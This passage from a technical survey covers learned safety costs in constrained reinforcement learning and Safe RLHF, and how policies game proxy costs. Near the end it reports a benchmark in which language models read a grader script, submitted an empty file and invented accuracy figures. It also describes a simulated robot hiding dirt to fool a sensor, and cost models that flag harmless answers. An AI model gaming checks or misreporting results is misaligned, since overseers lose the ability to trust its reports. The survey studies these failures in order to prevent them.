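| Pairwise comparisons | which of two answers is more harmful | whether either is acceptable |

### Event counts and safe demonstrations

The robot benchmarks discussed so far mostly use hand-written costs. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but in their experiments Ray and colleagues used only an aggregate cost, which is 1 for any step with at least one unsafe interaction. A step therefore counts as 1 against the budget of 25 whether the robot touches a vase, hits a moving object, or does both.

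Anyone can read such a cost and see what it counts. It suits harms that consist of a few events a sensor can detect, but it suits driving much less well, as Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. A full list of unsafe driving behaviors would have to include aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and much else, and the cost would depend on the position of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian.

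Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint from an expert's behavior, which avoids the need for the list. The learner is given the reward, and the method assumes that the expert earns as much of it as the unknown constraint allows. If the expert never takes a more rewarding option, the constraint presumably forbids it. Suppose an expert always steers the delivery robot through the back corridor and delivers 8 parcels, although the main corridor would allow 12. The learner infers that something about the main corridor is forbidden.

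However, the learner can't tell what the expert was avoiding. It may have been the crowd, the wet floor or the glass doors, and only the glass doors would be a reason to avoid the main corridor when it is empty and dry. The expert also never drove into the stairwell, but there are no parcels there, so the learner gets no evidence that stairs are dangerous. And if the expert didn't know about the main corridor, the learner infers a constraint that doesn't exist.

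The method needs demonstrations that are safe and earn close to the highest possible reward. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, argue that such data are hard to collect because real datasets contain mediocre and unsafe runs. Chirra and colleagues add that a person may be unable to demonstrate a task for a robot with a very different body. The argument for using labels is that judging a run is usually easier than performing a perfect one.

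### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

The method of Chirra and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs a batch of episodes.
2. An evaluator labels segments of these episodes as safe or unsafe. A segment can be a single step or a whole episode, and one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe.
3. A network learns from the labels which steps are unsafe. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to those steps and 0 to the rest.
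4. PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy with this cost and a budget that the designers chose in advance.

Step 3 must identify which time steps in a long segment made it unsafe. The direct approach multiplies the predicted probabilities that each time step is safe, then compares the product with the label. In long episodes the product gets so close to zero that training becomes unstable. For example, a thousand time steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.00004.

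RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier predicts what share of the appearances of a given kind of step are in safe segments. If that share is below half, the step gets a cost of 1.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a wide lobby on its way to a narrow passage where it often collides. If the evaluator labels 60 of 100 such shifts unsafe, RLSF assigns a cost to crossing the lobby because most shifts that include it were labeled unsafe, even though nothing bad ever happens there.

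If the evaluator is always right, the classifier can't mistake an unsafe step for a safe one, because an unsafe step never appears in a segment labeled safe. The learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true cost. The proof assumes a perfectly fitted classifier and feedback on every kind of step.

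Learning a cost from labeled segments also assumes that the evaluator notices every harm. Random lapses matter little, because an unsafe step that the evaluator overlooks 30% of the time still appears mostly in segments labeled unsafe and still gets a cost. But an evaluator who watches from the front and never sees the robot scrape its sides will label every scrape safe, and more labels from the same view won't help.

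The experiments don't test this, because a script produced the labels from the simulator's true cost. They do show how much the method loses by having to learn the cost. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian, which is given the true cost, with RLSF, which learns it. The first number in each cell is the return. The second is the share of unsafe steps in the first three tasks, which have a budget of zero, and the cost per episode in the last two, which have a budget of 40.

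| Task | Labels cover | True cost known | Cost learned by RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | whole episodes | 45.3, 0.4% | 36.4, 1.9% |
| Car Circle | whole episodes | 14.3, 0.8% | 9.4, 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah | whole episodes | 2,787, 0.4% | 2,113, 0.1% |
| Point Goal | single steps | 26.2, 34.2 | 24.7, 35.1 |
| Car Goal | single steps | 27.4, 41.7 | 24.3, 41.3 |

The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because the figures for the known cost come from the best run, while those for RLSF are averages over six. In this comparison, RLSF lost 6% to 11% of the return with labels on single steps and 20% to 35% with labels on whole episodes. Overcautious costs like the one for the lobby would produce this pattern, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Raising the budget to compensate improved results on Car Circle, but designers lose the guarantee if they raise it by more than the overestimate.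 Chirra and colleagues didn't attempt whole-episode labels on the obstacle courses, where the robot touches small objects only briefly.

RLSF saves the evaluator's time by sending only episodes that contain enough new situations. In one comparison, it used about 1,950 queries and produced better results than random or uncertainty-based selection did with a budget of 2,000.

### Moving a learned cost to another robot

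Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a cost learned with one robot works for another. They learned a cost with the simple Point robot, leaving out inputs about the robot's own body, such as speed and acceleration. They then froze this cost and used it to train Doggo, the four-legged robot, from scratch without further labels.

| Task | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with the cost from Point |
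|---|---|---|
| Circle (budget 0) | return 2.69, 0.63% unsafe steps | return 2.00, 0.18% unsafe steps |
| Goal (budget 40) | return 1.45, cost 40.9 | return 1.20, cost 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost as with the true cost, but it earned less reward. The Goal result is weak evidence because Doggo barely learned that task with either cost. Its return was below 1.5, compared with about 25 for Point.

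This transfer also differs from the one in the conjecture. Ray and colleagues had in mind a prohibition that carries over to a new task, whereas here the task and its hazards stayed the same and only the robot's body changed. Someone had to decide which inputs were irrelevant to safety. That choice was reasonable for obstacles on a flat floor but would be wrong for a rule about speed, because a heavy robot can injure someone at a speed that is harmless for a light one.

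### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF needs a budget from the designers. Low and Kumar built TraCeS for cases where the designers don't supply one, so it also has to learn the budget from labels. Each episode, or part of one, has a single label, which is "safe" if its total cost stayed within a limit hidden from the learner.

Labels that only mark each episode as safe or unsafe can't determine the cost and the budget separately. A natural model gives the probability that an episode is safe as σ(b − C), where C is its total cost, b is the budget and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A cost of 8 with a budget of 10 gives σ(2), or about 88%. A cost of 23 with a budget of 25 gives the same probability, so adding 15 to the budget and to every episode's total cost changes no prediction.

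TraCeS avoids the ambiguity by estimating the probability that an episode is still safe, instead of learning either number. At each step, its network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the product of the factors so far. If the factors are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the probability falls to 50% at the third step, so TraCeS attributes the risk to that step. Because the factors can't exceed 1, no later action can make an unsafe episode safe again. This fits robot costs that are never negative.

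The policy then has to keep at least a share of its episodes safe, 90% in the experiments. This is a chance constraint. To make training practical, Low and Kumar replace it with a limit on a sum of logarithms:

E[−ln f_0 − ln f_1 − … − ln f_T] ≤ −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105,

where f_t is the factor at step t. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the original one, if the factors are right. The limit can be much stricter, however. Suppose 95% of episodes are certainly safe and the other 5% have only a 1% chance of being safe. The estimated share of safe episodes is just over 95%, but the average sum is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit.

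The version they finally optimise discounts later steps, which can undo this caution. With γ = 0.99, a step at time 500 has a weight of 0.0066. Even if every episode contained a factor of 0.01 at that step, the factor would add only 0.03 to the sum. The policy would appear to comply although 99% of its episodes were unsafe. Teams using the method on long tasks should therefore also check the undiscounted share of safe episodes.

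On a range of simulated control tasks, Low and Kumar report results close to what PPO-Lagrangian achieves when given the true constraints. A script supplied the labels, as with RLSF, so it is still unclear how well the method works when human labelers disagree or change their minds.

### Safe RLHF: separate judgements of help and harm

Event counts are impractical for language models because harmful answers take too many forms. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and put the harm into a constraint. To their knowledge, this was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning.

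Their annotators judge answers in two stages. They first label each answer safe or unsafe, where safe means posing no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm and misinformation about safety. Then they compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they rate a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless.

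Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). This supports the conjecture that separate "do"s and "don't"s are easier to learn. The harmlessness labels are still uncertain, since annotators disagreed in about a third of those comparisons.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the standard way. The cost model is a language model of the same size, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number C. For each pair, let C_h be its score for the more harmful answer and C_l its score for the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Training minimises

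−ln σ(C_h − C_l) − ln σ(s_h C_h) − ln σ(s_l C_l).

The first term rewards the correct order, but it depends only on the difference between the scores, so it alone cannot set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The other two terms use the labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

Suppose the more harmful answer is unsafe and scores 2, and the other is safe and scores −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If we add 5 to both scores, the first term stays the same, but the safe answer now scores 4 and its label term rises from 0.31 to 4.02. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which the constraint needs for its budget to be meaningful.

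A cost score learned from annotators' comparisons doesn't measure the amount of harm in an answer. A difference of 1 between two answers to the same prompt means that the odds of an annotator choosing the higher-scoring one as more harmful are about 2.7 to 1. A score of 4 doesn't mean that an answer is twice as harmful as one with a score of 2. And because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, no comparison shows whether a cruel joke in reply to one prompt is worse than a dangerous recipe in reply to another. The constraint nevertheless averages the scores over prompts as if they had a common unit of harm.

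### The multiplier loop and the three rounds

Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every answer score at or below zero. They consider this too hard to enforce directly, so they limit the average score instead, which permits safety compensation. The language model learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, with the same division by 1 + λ that Bohez and colleagues used. After each update, λ changes according to

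ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average score − budget),

where α is a step size and the average is a running one over recent answers. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without clipping. It also makes the speed of the response depend on λ itself. With α = 0.04 and an average score 2 above the budget, λ takes 7 updates to go from 1 to 2 but more than 110 to go from 0.1 to 1. After a long safe stretch has shrunk λ, the penalty is slow to return.

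Researchers ran the full procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a model that answered the evaluation prompts harmfully about half the time. In each round, the current model gave three to six answers to every prompt, annotators judged the answers in pairs, and researchers trained new reward and cost models on those judgements. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to break the latest model. The table gives each round's budget and its cost model's accuracy on held-out judgements.

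| Round | Budget | Pairs ranked correctly | Safe/unsafe label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The cost models' accuracy on labels fell by 11 points after the first round, probably because the later data contained the new attack prompts and fewer obviously harmful answers. Rounds 2 and 3 both used a budget of −3, but each round has its own cost model, so −3 may not represent the same level of safety in both.

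Repeating the annotation matters because training changes the language model's answers. A cost model trained only on Alpaca's answers may score the answers of Alpaca's successor incorrectly, and the language model could learn to exploit those errors. New labels on the latest answers correct some of the errors before the next round.

### Results by cost model and by human raters

For the evaluation, Dai and colleagues trained an additional cost model on judgements from all three rounds. Under this model, Alpaca's answers were split about evenly between costs above zero (unsafe) and below zero (safe). Costs shifted lower after the first round, and fewer answers were above zero after the second. After the third, rewards rose while most answers stayed below zero. The model gave the right safety label 86% of the time, so it can show a large shift but can't confirm a very low rate of harm.

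Human raters found harmful content in 53.1% of Alpaca's answers and 2.45% of the final model's. In direct comparisons, they rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 above it on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very small and very large weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and GPT-4 rated even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 below the adaptive multiplier.

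The human figures are the best evidence that the learned cost captured real harm, because they didn't come from a cost model. But the raters were crowdworkers from the same project, and the prompts followed the same 14 categories. The raters could catch cases where the cost model misapplied the agreed definition of harm, but they were unlikely to catch harms that the definition left out. Other tests have been less favourable. In the RePO comparison, GPT-4 rated only 51% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe. The gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, because that test used different prompts and a different judge, and a single percentage means little without knowing both.

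Later methods have changed how the cost model's scores are used. RePO stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, and HC-RLHF adds a statistical test before release. Both still rely on a learned cost model to identify harm.

### Do comparisons make harmless answers look harmful?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that comparisons between two harmless answers force the model to rate one as more harmful, which can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They also argue that the model reacts to alarming words regardless of context.

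Pandit and colleagues support the claim about ranking with a calculation. One very safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and another safe answer repeatedly loses to it on harmlessness. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairs but only five labels, so they weight the ranking term twice as heavily as the label term. The score that minimizes the combined loss for the second answer is then about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

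The loss that Dai and colleagues published uses a different weighting. It includes the label terms in every pair, so each new comparison adds as much weight to the label as to the ranking. With equal weights, the best score for the second answer is half of −0.9, or −0.45, which still classifies it as safe. More comparisons with safe answers can't push the score above zero, and comparisons with harmful answers lower it.

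In another calculation, Pandit and colleagues put the safe answer in the position that Dai and colleagues reserve for the more harmful one. This gives a correctly ordered pair a loss of 12.2, which looks like a heavy penalty for a correct judgement. With the answers in the right positions, the loss is about 0.44. Neither calculation therefore reveals a structural flaw. A real network can still misplace safe answers because it can't set each score freely, but this has to be shown by testing.

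### Alarming words in harmless answers

The evidence about words begins with two examples. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. In the other, someone asks for sensitive information from government databases and is refused and told that social engineering is dangerous and unethical.

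| Answer | Safe RLHF cost model (unsafe above 0) | Classifier of Pandit and colleagues (unsafe above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking for a novel | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Refusal to help with databases | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The two columns use different scales. The classifier outputs a probability, but a Safe RLHF score can be any number. Applying σ to 0.80 and 0.70 gives probabilities of about 69% and 67%, so the Safe RLHF model is still wrong about both answers, but it isn't very confident. The critics also chose the examples, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

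Larger tests suggest that false alarms are common, at least with the version of the Safe RLHF cost model that Pandit and colleagues ran. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, it flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own classifier, which they trained on the Safe RLHF training data for this test, missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. XSTest, a published set of prompts, includes 250 harmless questions with alarming words. On a score that mostly reflects how a cost model treats answers to those questions, the classifier got 0.91 and 0.96 for two sets of answers, while the Safe RLHF model got 0.07 and 0.32.

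These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues. An accuracy of 86% would mean about 140 errors in 1,000, and Pandit and colleagues found 422. Every error was a safe answer with too high a score, so all the scores may have shifted upwards, for instance because the model version or text formatting was different. In that case, the model might still rank answers well. Sensitivity to words would also explain the errors. Pandit and colleagues don't report whether another cut-off would have separated safe answers from unsafe ones, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

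A cost model that overrates harm makes the language model too cautious and therefore less helpful, but doesn't by itself let harmful answers through. When humans checked 94 answers that the Safe RLHF model had accepted, they agreed with it on 91% of them, the same rate as for the 786 that the classifier had accepted. The opposite error is more worrying, because a harmful answer in mild words can score below zero.

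### A classifier in place of comparisons

Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on labels alone. They collected 3,680 prompts with answers, about 2,280 of them written and labelled by a human expert, and used 2,500 for training. They also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the part of the average cost above the budget. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained four language models and had people judge the answers:

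| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Classifier | multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Classifier | fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 11 points, and changing only the training method raised it by 6. Making both changes raised it by nearly 30 points, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much more than the two separate gains combined. The prompts came from the critics' collection, which they designed around the weaknesses of earlier cost models. This favours their method, although human judges rated the answers, which makes the result more convincing than scores from their classifier would.

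The method guarantees less than the word "certifiable" in the paper's title suggests. Under the theorem, a large enough penalty keeps the average cost within a small distance of the budget, provided that training finds the best policy. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty that they chose by experiment. Even a penalty that met the theorem's condition would limit only the classifier's average output, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that the classifier fails to recognise.

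Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's output as the cost, but it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. In their view, the language model learns which way to improve from the comparisons and when it has improved enough from the labels. The conflicting results may come from the data. A few thousand carefully chosen labels can teach distinctions that a larger, noisier set does not, and Pandit and colleagues deliberately included safe answers with alarming words. A fair test would train both kinds of cost model on the same answers, use the same training method for the policy, and have a third party choose the prompts and judges.

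The two teams also disagree about what counts as harm. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Under this rule, a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who ask the same question should get the same answer. Someone who thinks the teacher should get a fuller answer will consider some labels wrong even if they follow the rule perfectly.

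Both cost models leave out severity. The classifier's average output roughly measures the share of answers that break the rule, so an insult and a working recipe for a poison can each get a cost close to 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest labels with several levels of harm. A team could then give the recipe a cost of 100 and the insult a cost of 1, but it would first have to decide how many times worse the recipe is than the insult.

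## How a policy games a proxy cost

A cost model that misses a few kinds of harm can still look accurate until a policy is trained against it. Training favours behaviour with a high reward and a low measured cost, which can include harmful behaviour whose cost the model underestimates.

### Random errors and gaming

Suppose a language model can give 100 kinds of harmful answer, all equally rewarding and all with a true cost of 1. The cost model scores 99 kinds correctly and gives the last kind a cost of 0.1. While the language model gives all 100 kinds equally often, the cost model underestimates the average harm by only 0.009. Training under a constraint then eliminates the 99 kinds and leaves the last, which the cost model underestimates by 0.9. The cost model still scores 99% of the original kinds correctly, but the language model no longer gives those answers.

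This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes this division as separating benign drift in a proxy from optimisation that exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective. The gap widens with optimisation pressure, whatever the optimiser intends. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise defines reward hacking by its effect, a systematic shift of probability towards outputs with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The language model in the example can do this by repeating what scored well, without planning to deceive anyone.

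A similar selection effect applies to the learner's own cost estimates. Wu and colleagues found that policies favour actions with underestimated future costs, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as the main reason for violations during training. New episodes can correct these estimates by returning the cost the policy actually incurred, but they can't correct a gamed proxy cost because the signal they return is itself wrong.

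### What the multiplier pays for missed harm

Let an action have reward r, true cost c and proxy cost ĉ. A learner with multiplier λ gives it the score

r − λĉ = (r − λc) + λ(c − ĉ).

The first bracket is the score the action would get with a correct cost. The other term is a bonus of λ for every unit of harm the proxy leaves out, so the bonus grows in proportion to λ.

A policy trained to maximise a proxy reward always gains from a higher score, whereas a cost constraint stops pushing the policy to lower its proxy cost once that cost is within budget. Moskovitz and colleagues used this property of constraints to limit reward gaming. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), developers using their method, Constrained PPO, first train policies to maximise a reward model and compare the results with a better "gold" model to find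 how high the proxy reward can go before it becomes misleading. They then train with a constraint that aims for that level and no higher.

Stopping at a threshold also avoids the most extreme proxy scores, which can be the least reliable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results, proved for particular families of distributions, in which the effect of strong selection for high proxy scores depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is relative to the true goal. A somewhat heavier tail makes such selection useless, and a still heavier one makes it harmful.

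A constraint on a proxy cost gives limited protection because the policy still maximises reward within the budget. If safe behaviour would sacrifice a lot of reward, λ, the penalty weight on the proxy cost, must rise a lot before the policy gives up harmful actions. As λ rises, the policy gains more by choosing harmful actions that the proxy misses, since these avoid the penalty. λ may then stop rising because the policy has found a harmful action with a low proxy cost.

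### A three-action example

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between three actions, and the budget is an average cost of 0.1.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden harm | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Compared with the safe action, open harm adds 0.8 to the reward and 1 to the proxy cost. Hidden harm adds 0.7 to the reward and only 0.1 to the proxy cost, which is 7 units of reward per unit of proxy cost. The policy therefore gets the most reward within its budget of 0.1 by choosing hidden harm every time, which uses the whole budget.

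| Constraint | Best policy | Reward | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | always open harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True cost at most 0.1 | open harm 10%, safe 90% | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proxy cost at most 0.1 | always hidden harm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The policy meets the proxy constraint exactly, but its true cost is ten times the budget. It does as much harm as a policy with no constraint and earns slightly less reward.

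Training with a multiplier reaches this policy quickly. With λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the learner chooses open harm twice, which raises λ to 0.18. Open harm now scores 0.82, hidden harm 0.882 and the safe action 0.2. The learner switches to hidden harm, whose proxy cost equals the budget, so λ stays at 0.18. Training looks better than in the earlier two-action example, where the policy oscillated forever, because the last iterate is stable and exactly on budget. The policy would also pass the t-test for held-out data, because every test episode has a proxy cost of 0.1.

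Tightening the budget to 0.05 makes λ rise much further. The best policy is then an even mix of hidden harm and the safe action, with a true cost of 0.5. The two actions tie only at λ = 7, and the learner needs about 1,360 rounds to raise λ that far because each round of hidden harm is only 0.05 over budget. With a correct cost, it would choose open harm for nine rounds before first trying the safe action.

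The result also depends on the reward for safe behaviour. If the safe action had a reward above about 0.89, the best policy under the same proxy constraint would choose it 90% of the time and open harm the other 10%, which would meet the true budget. The cost model's error would be just as large, but exploiting it would not increase the policy's reward. A team can therefore reduce gaming by making safe behaviour more rewarding, even if it can't find the errors in its cost model.

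### Hackable rewards and hackable costs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ improves one reward and worsens the other.

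Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently similar one. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the space of these frequencies, policies with equal reward lie on parallel lines or planes. If one reward's lines or planes cross the other's, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies with nearly the best reward or to nearly deterministic policies, since both sets contain an open set.

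Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot definitely cleans or doesn't clean each room. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, although the true values are 0.5 and 1. Constrained problems often need random policies, so they can rarely rely on the set of policies being finite.

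The theorem applies to costs if we treat a cost as a negative reward. In the three-action example, a policy that chooses open harm half the time and the safe action otherwise has a proxy cost and a true cost of 0.5 each. Switching to a policy that always chooses hidden harm lowers the proxy cost to 0.1 but raises the true cost to 1, so the two costs are hackable.

But a constraint doesn't need a proxy that ranks every policy correctly. It needs every policy within the proxy budget to be within the true budget, and this is a different requirement:

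- A hackable proxy can meet it. If hidden harm had a proxy cost of 2, the proxy would wrongly prefer constant open harm to a policy with 60% hidden harm and 40% safe actions. Yet every policy with a proxy cost of at most 0.1 would also have a true cost of at most 0.1.
- An unhackable proxy can fail it. A proxy equal to a tenth of the true cost ranks all policies perfectly, but a proxy budget of 0.1 would then allow constant harm.

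A constraint on a proxy cost is safe if the proxy never underestimates the true cost in any state. The guarantee for costs learned from safe and unsafe labels relied on this condition. The proxy can overestimate the true cost by a large amount and still meet the condition, although the policy may then give up reward unnecessarily. Designers also have to recognise every harm.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation, and they list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to pure reward maximisation. A correct cost constraint limits the available policies, but it still leaves an imperfect reward hackable among the feasible ones if at least one policy is strictly within the budget. Slightly different policies are then within the budget too, so the feasible set contains an open set and the theorem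 applies.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Training may never reach the policies for which a proxy is wrong, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Stronger policies and abrupt shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained policy networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

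In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the stopped car made no progress. Another proxy, which measured speed only near the merge, also led to an abrupt shift. A cost based on the delivery robot's front bumper likewise covers only part of the area where harm can occur.

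Training length and control precision mattered as well as network size. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but later lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Gaming occurred even where the two rewards were clearly positively correlated.

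The insulin result is harder to interpret because whether a policy has gamed a proxy depends on which true objective the designers choose. The proxy was a medical risk score, and the true objective was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. A patient who cared only about health would still consider this a success.

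Newer evidence from language models partly contradicts the trend with size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. When they used their crudest reward, a larger model acting as judge found hacking in 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest's. Pan and colleagues' networks learned their tasks directly from the proxy, whereas these models could already answer such questions. A larger model can probably produce an honest answer more easily, so a shortcut would add less to its reward. Even so, in 54.9% of comparisons, the judge scored the largest model's answer lower after reinforcement learning than before.

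*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that require running programs and editing files. In one task, a model that had to train and evaluate a classifier read the checking script and found that it never opened the trained classifier. The model then submitted an empty file in place of the classifier, along with invented accuracy figures. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

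Thaman also found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, where it was more difficult to solve the task legitimately. This fits the three-action example, in which the policy gains from gaming the proxy only if the safe action earns too little reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also argues that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy can still improve on the present situation. Neither result is about a cost with a budget, but training a constrained policy also involves a hard search for reward among the options its cost allows.

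### Direct evidence about costs

Nearly all experiments on gaming concern rewards. It is hard to find one that trains a policy under a deliberately wrong constraint cost and then measures the true cost. Studies that involve both gaming and a constraint more often use a correct cost to compensate for a faulty reward. In the tutoring simulation of *MC-CPO* (2026), for example, a constraint reduced the policy's probability of hacking the reward from 99.9% to 0.04%, and the return fell from 0.999 to 0.600.

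*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot on a 5-by-5 grid that can carry dirt from four cells to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. When Osei trained the robot on the sensor's count alone, its final policy hid dirt twice and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each unit of dirt that was hidden or still in the robot's hands at the end, and the new policy hid nothing and delivered two units.

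In this grid, the gain in the sensor's count always equals the deliveries plus the cost. The cost therefore measures the sensor's error exactly, and the robot cannot game it. This is possible because Osei knew both ways to cheat and included each in the cost. If the cost covered only hidden dirt, the robot could pick up a unit and keep it, raising the sensor's count by one without adding to the cost. The grid would then test cost gaming.

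Osei reports that the repair eliminated gaming, but the final policy still ended the episode holding one unit of dirt, which counts as an exploit under the cost. The penalty alone does not explain the improvement, because recorded examples of genuine cleaning also made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote these examples, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained robot.

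*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines the proxy cost problem for choosing among finished answers rather than for training. A learned safety score accepts every answer above a threshold, and safety hacking occurs when the procedure returns an accepted answer that is unsafe. Returning no answer doesn't count as safety hacking. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe and these have the highest rewards. A procedure that picks the accepted answer with the highest reward returns an unsafe one 1% of the time with one accepted candidate, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The rate rises because the procedure chooses from more candidates, even though the safety score is equally accurate in each case.

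Figures from Peng and colleagues' comparison of safety methods weakly suggest that training has the same effect. The cost model rated a larger share of Alpaca's answers safe than GPT-4 did, and the gap grew from 20 percentage points before safety training to 39 after Safe RLHF. The gap grew for all six combinations of model and method, by between 1 and 19 points. We would expect this if the models had partly learned to satisfy the cost model. But GPT-4 judged a largely different set of prompts, and the two percentages could rise by different amounts even without gaming. GPT-4 also rated more answers safe after training in every case, so the constraint did reduce harm, though perhaps by less than the cost model's scores suggest.

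One reason for the partial success may be that Safe RLHF penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, which limits how far it can search for errors in the cost model. Dai and colleagues apply half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost. They then divide the training signal by 1 + λ, so the penalty keeps the same weight however high the multiplier λ rises.

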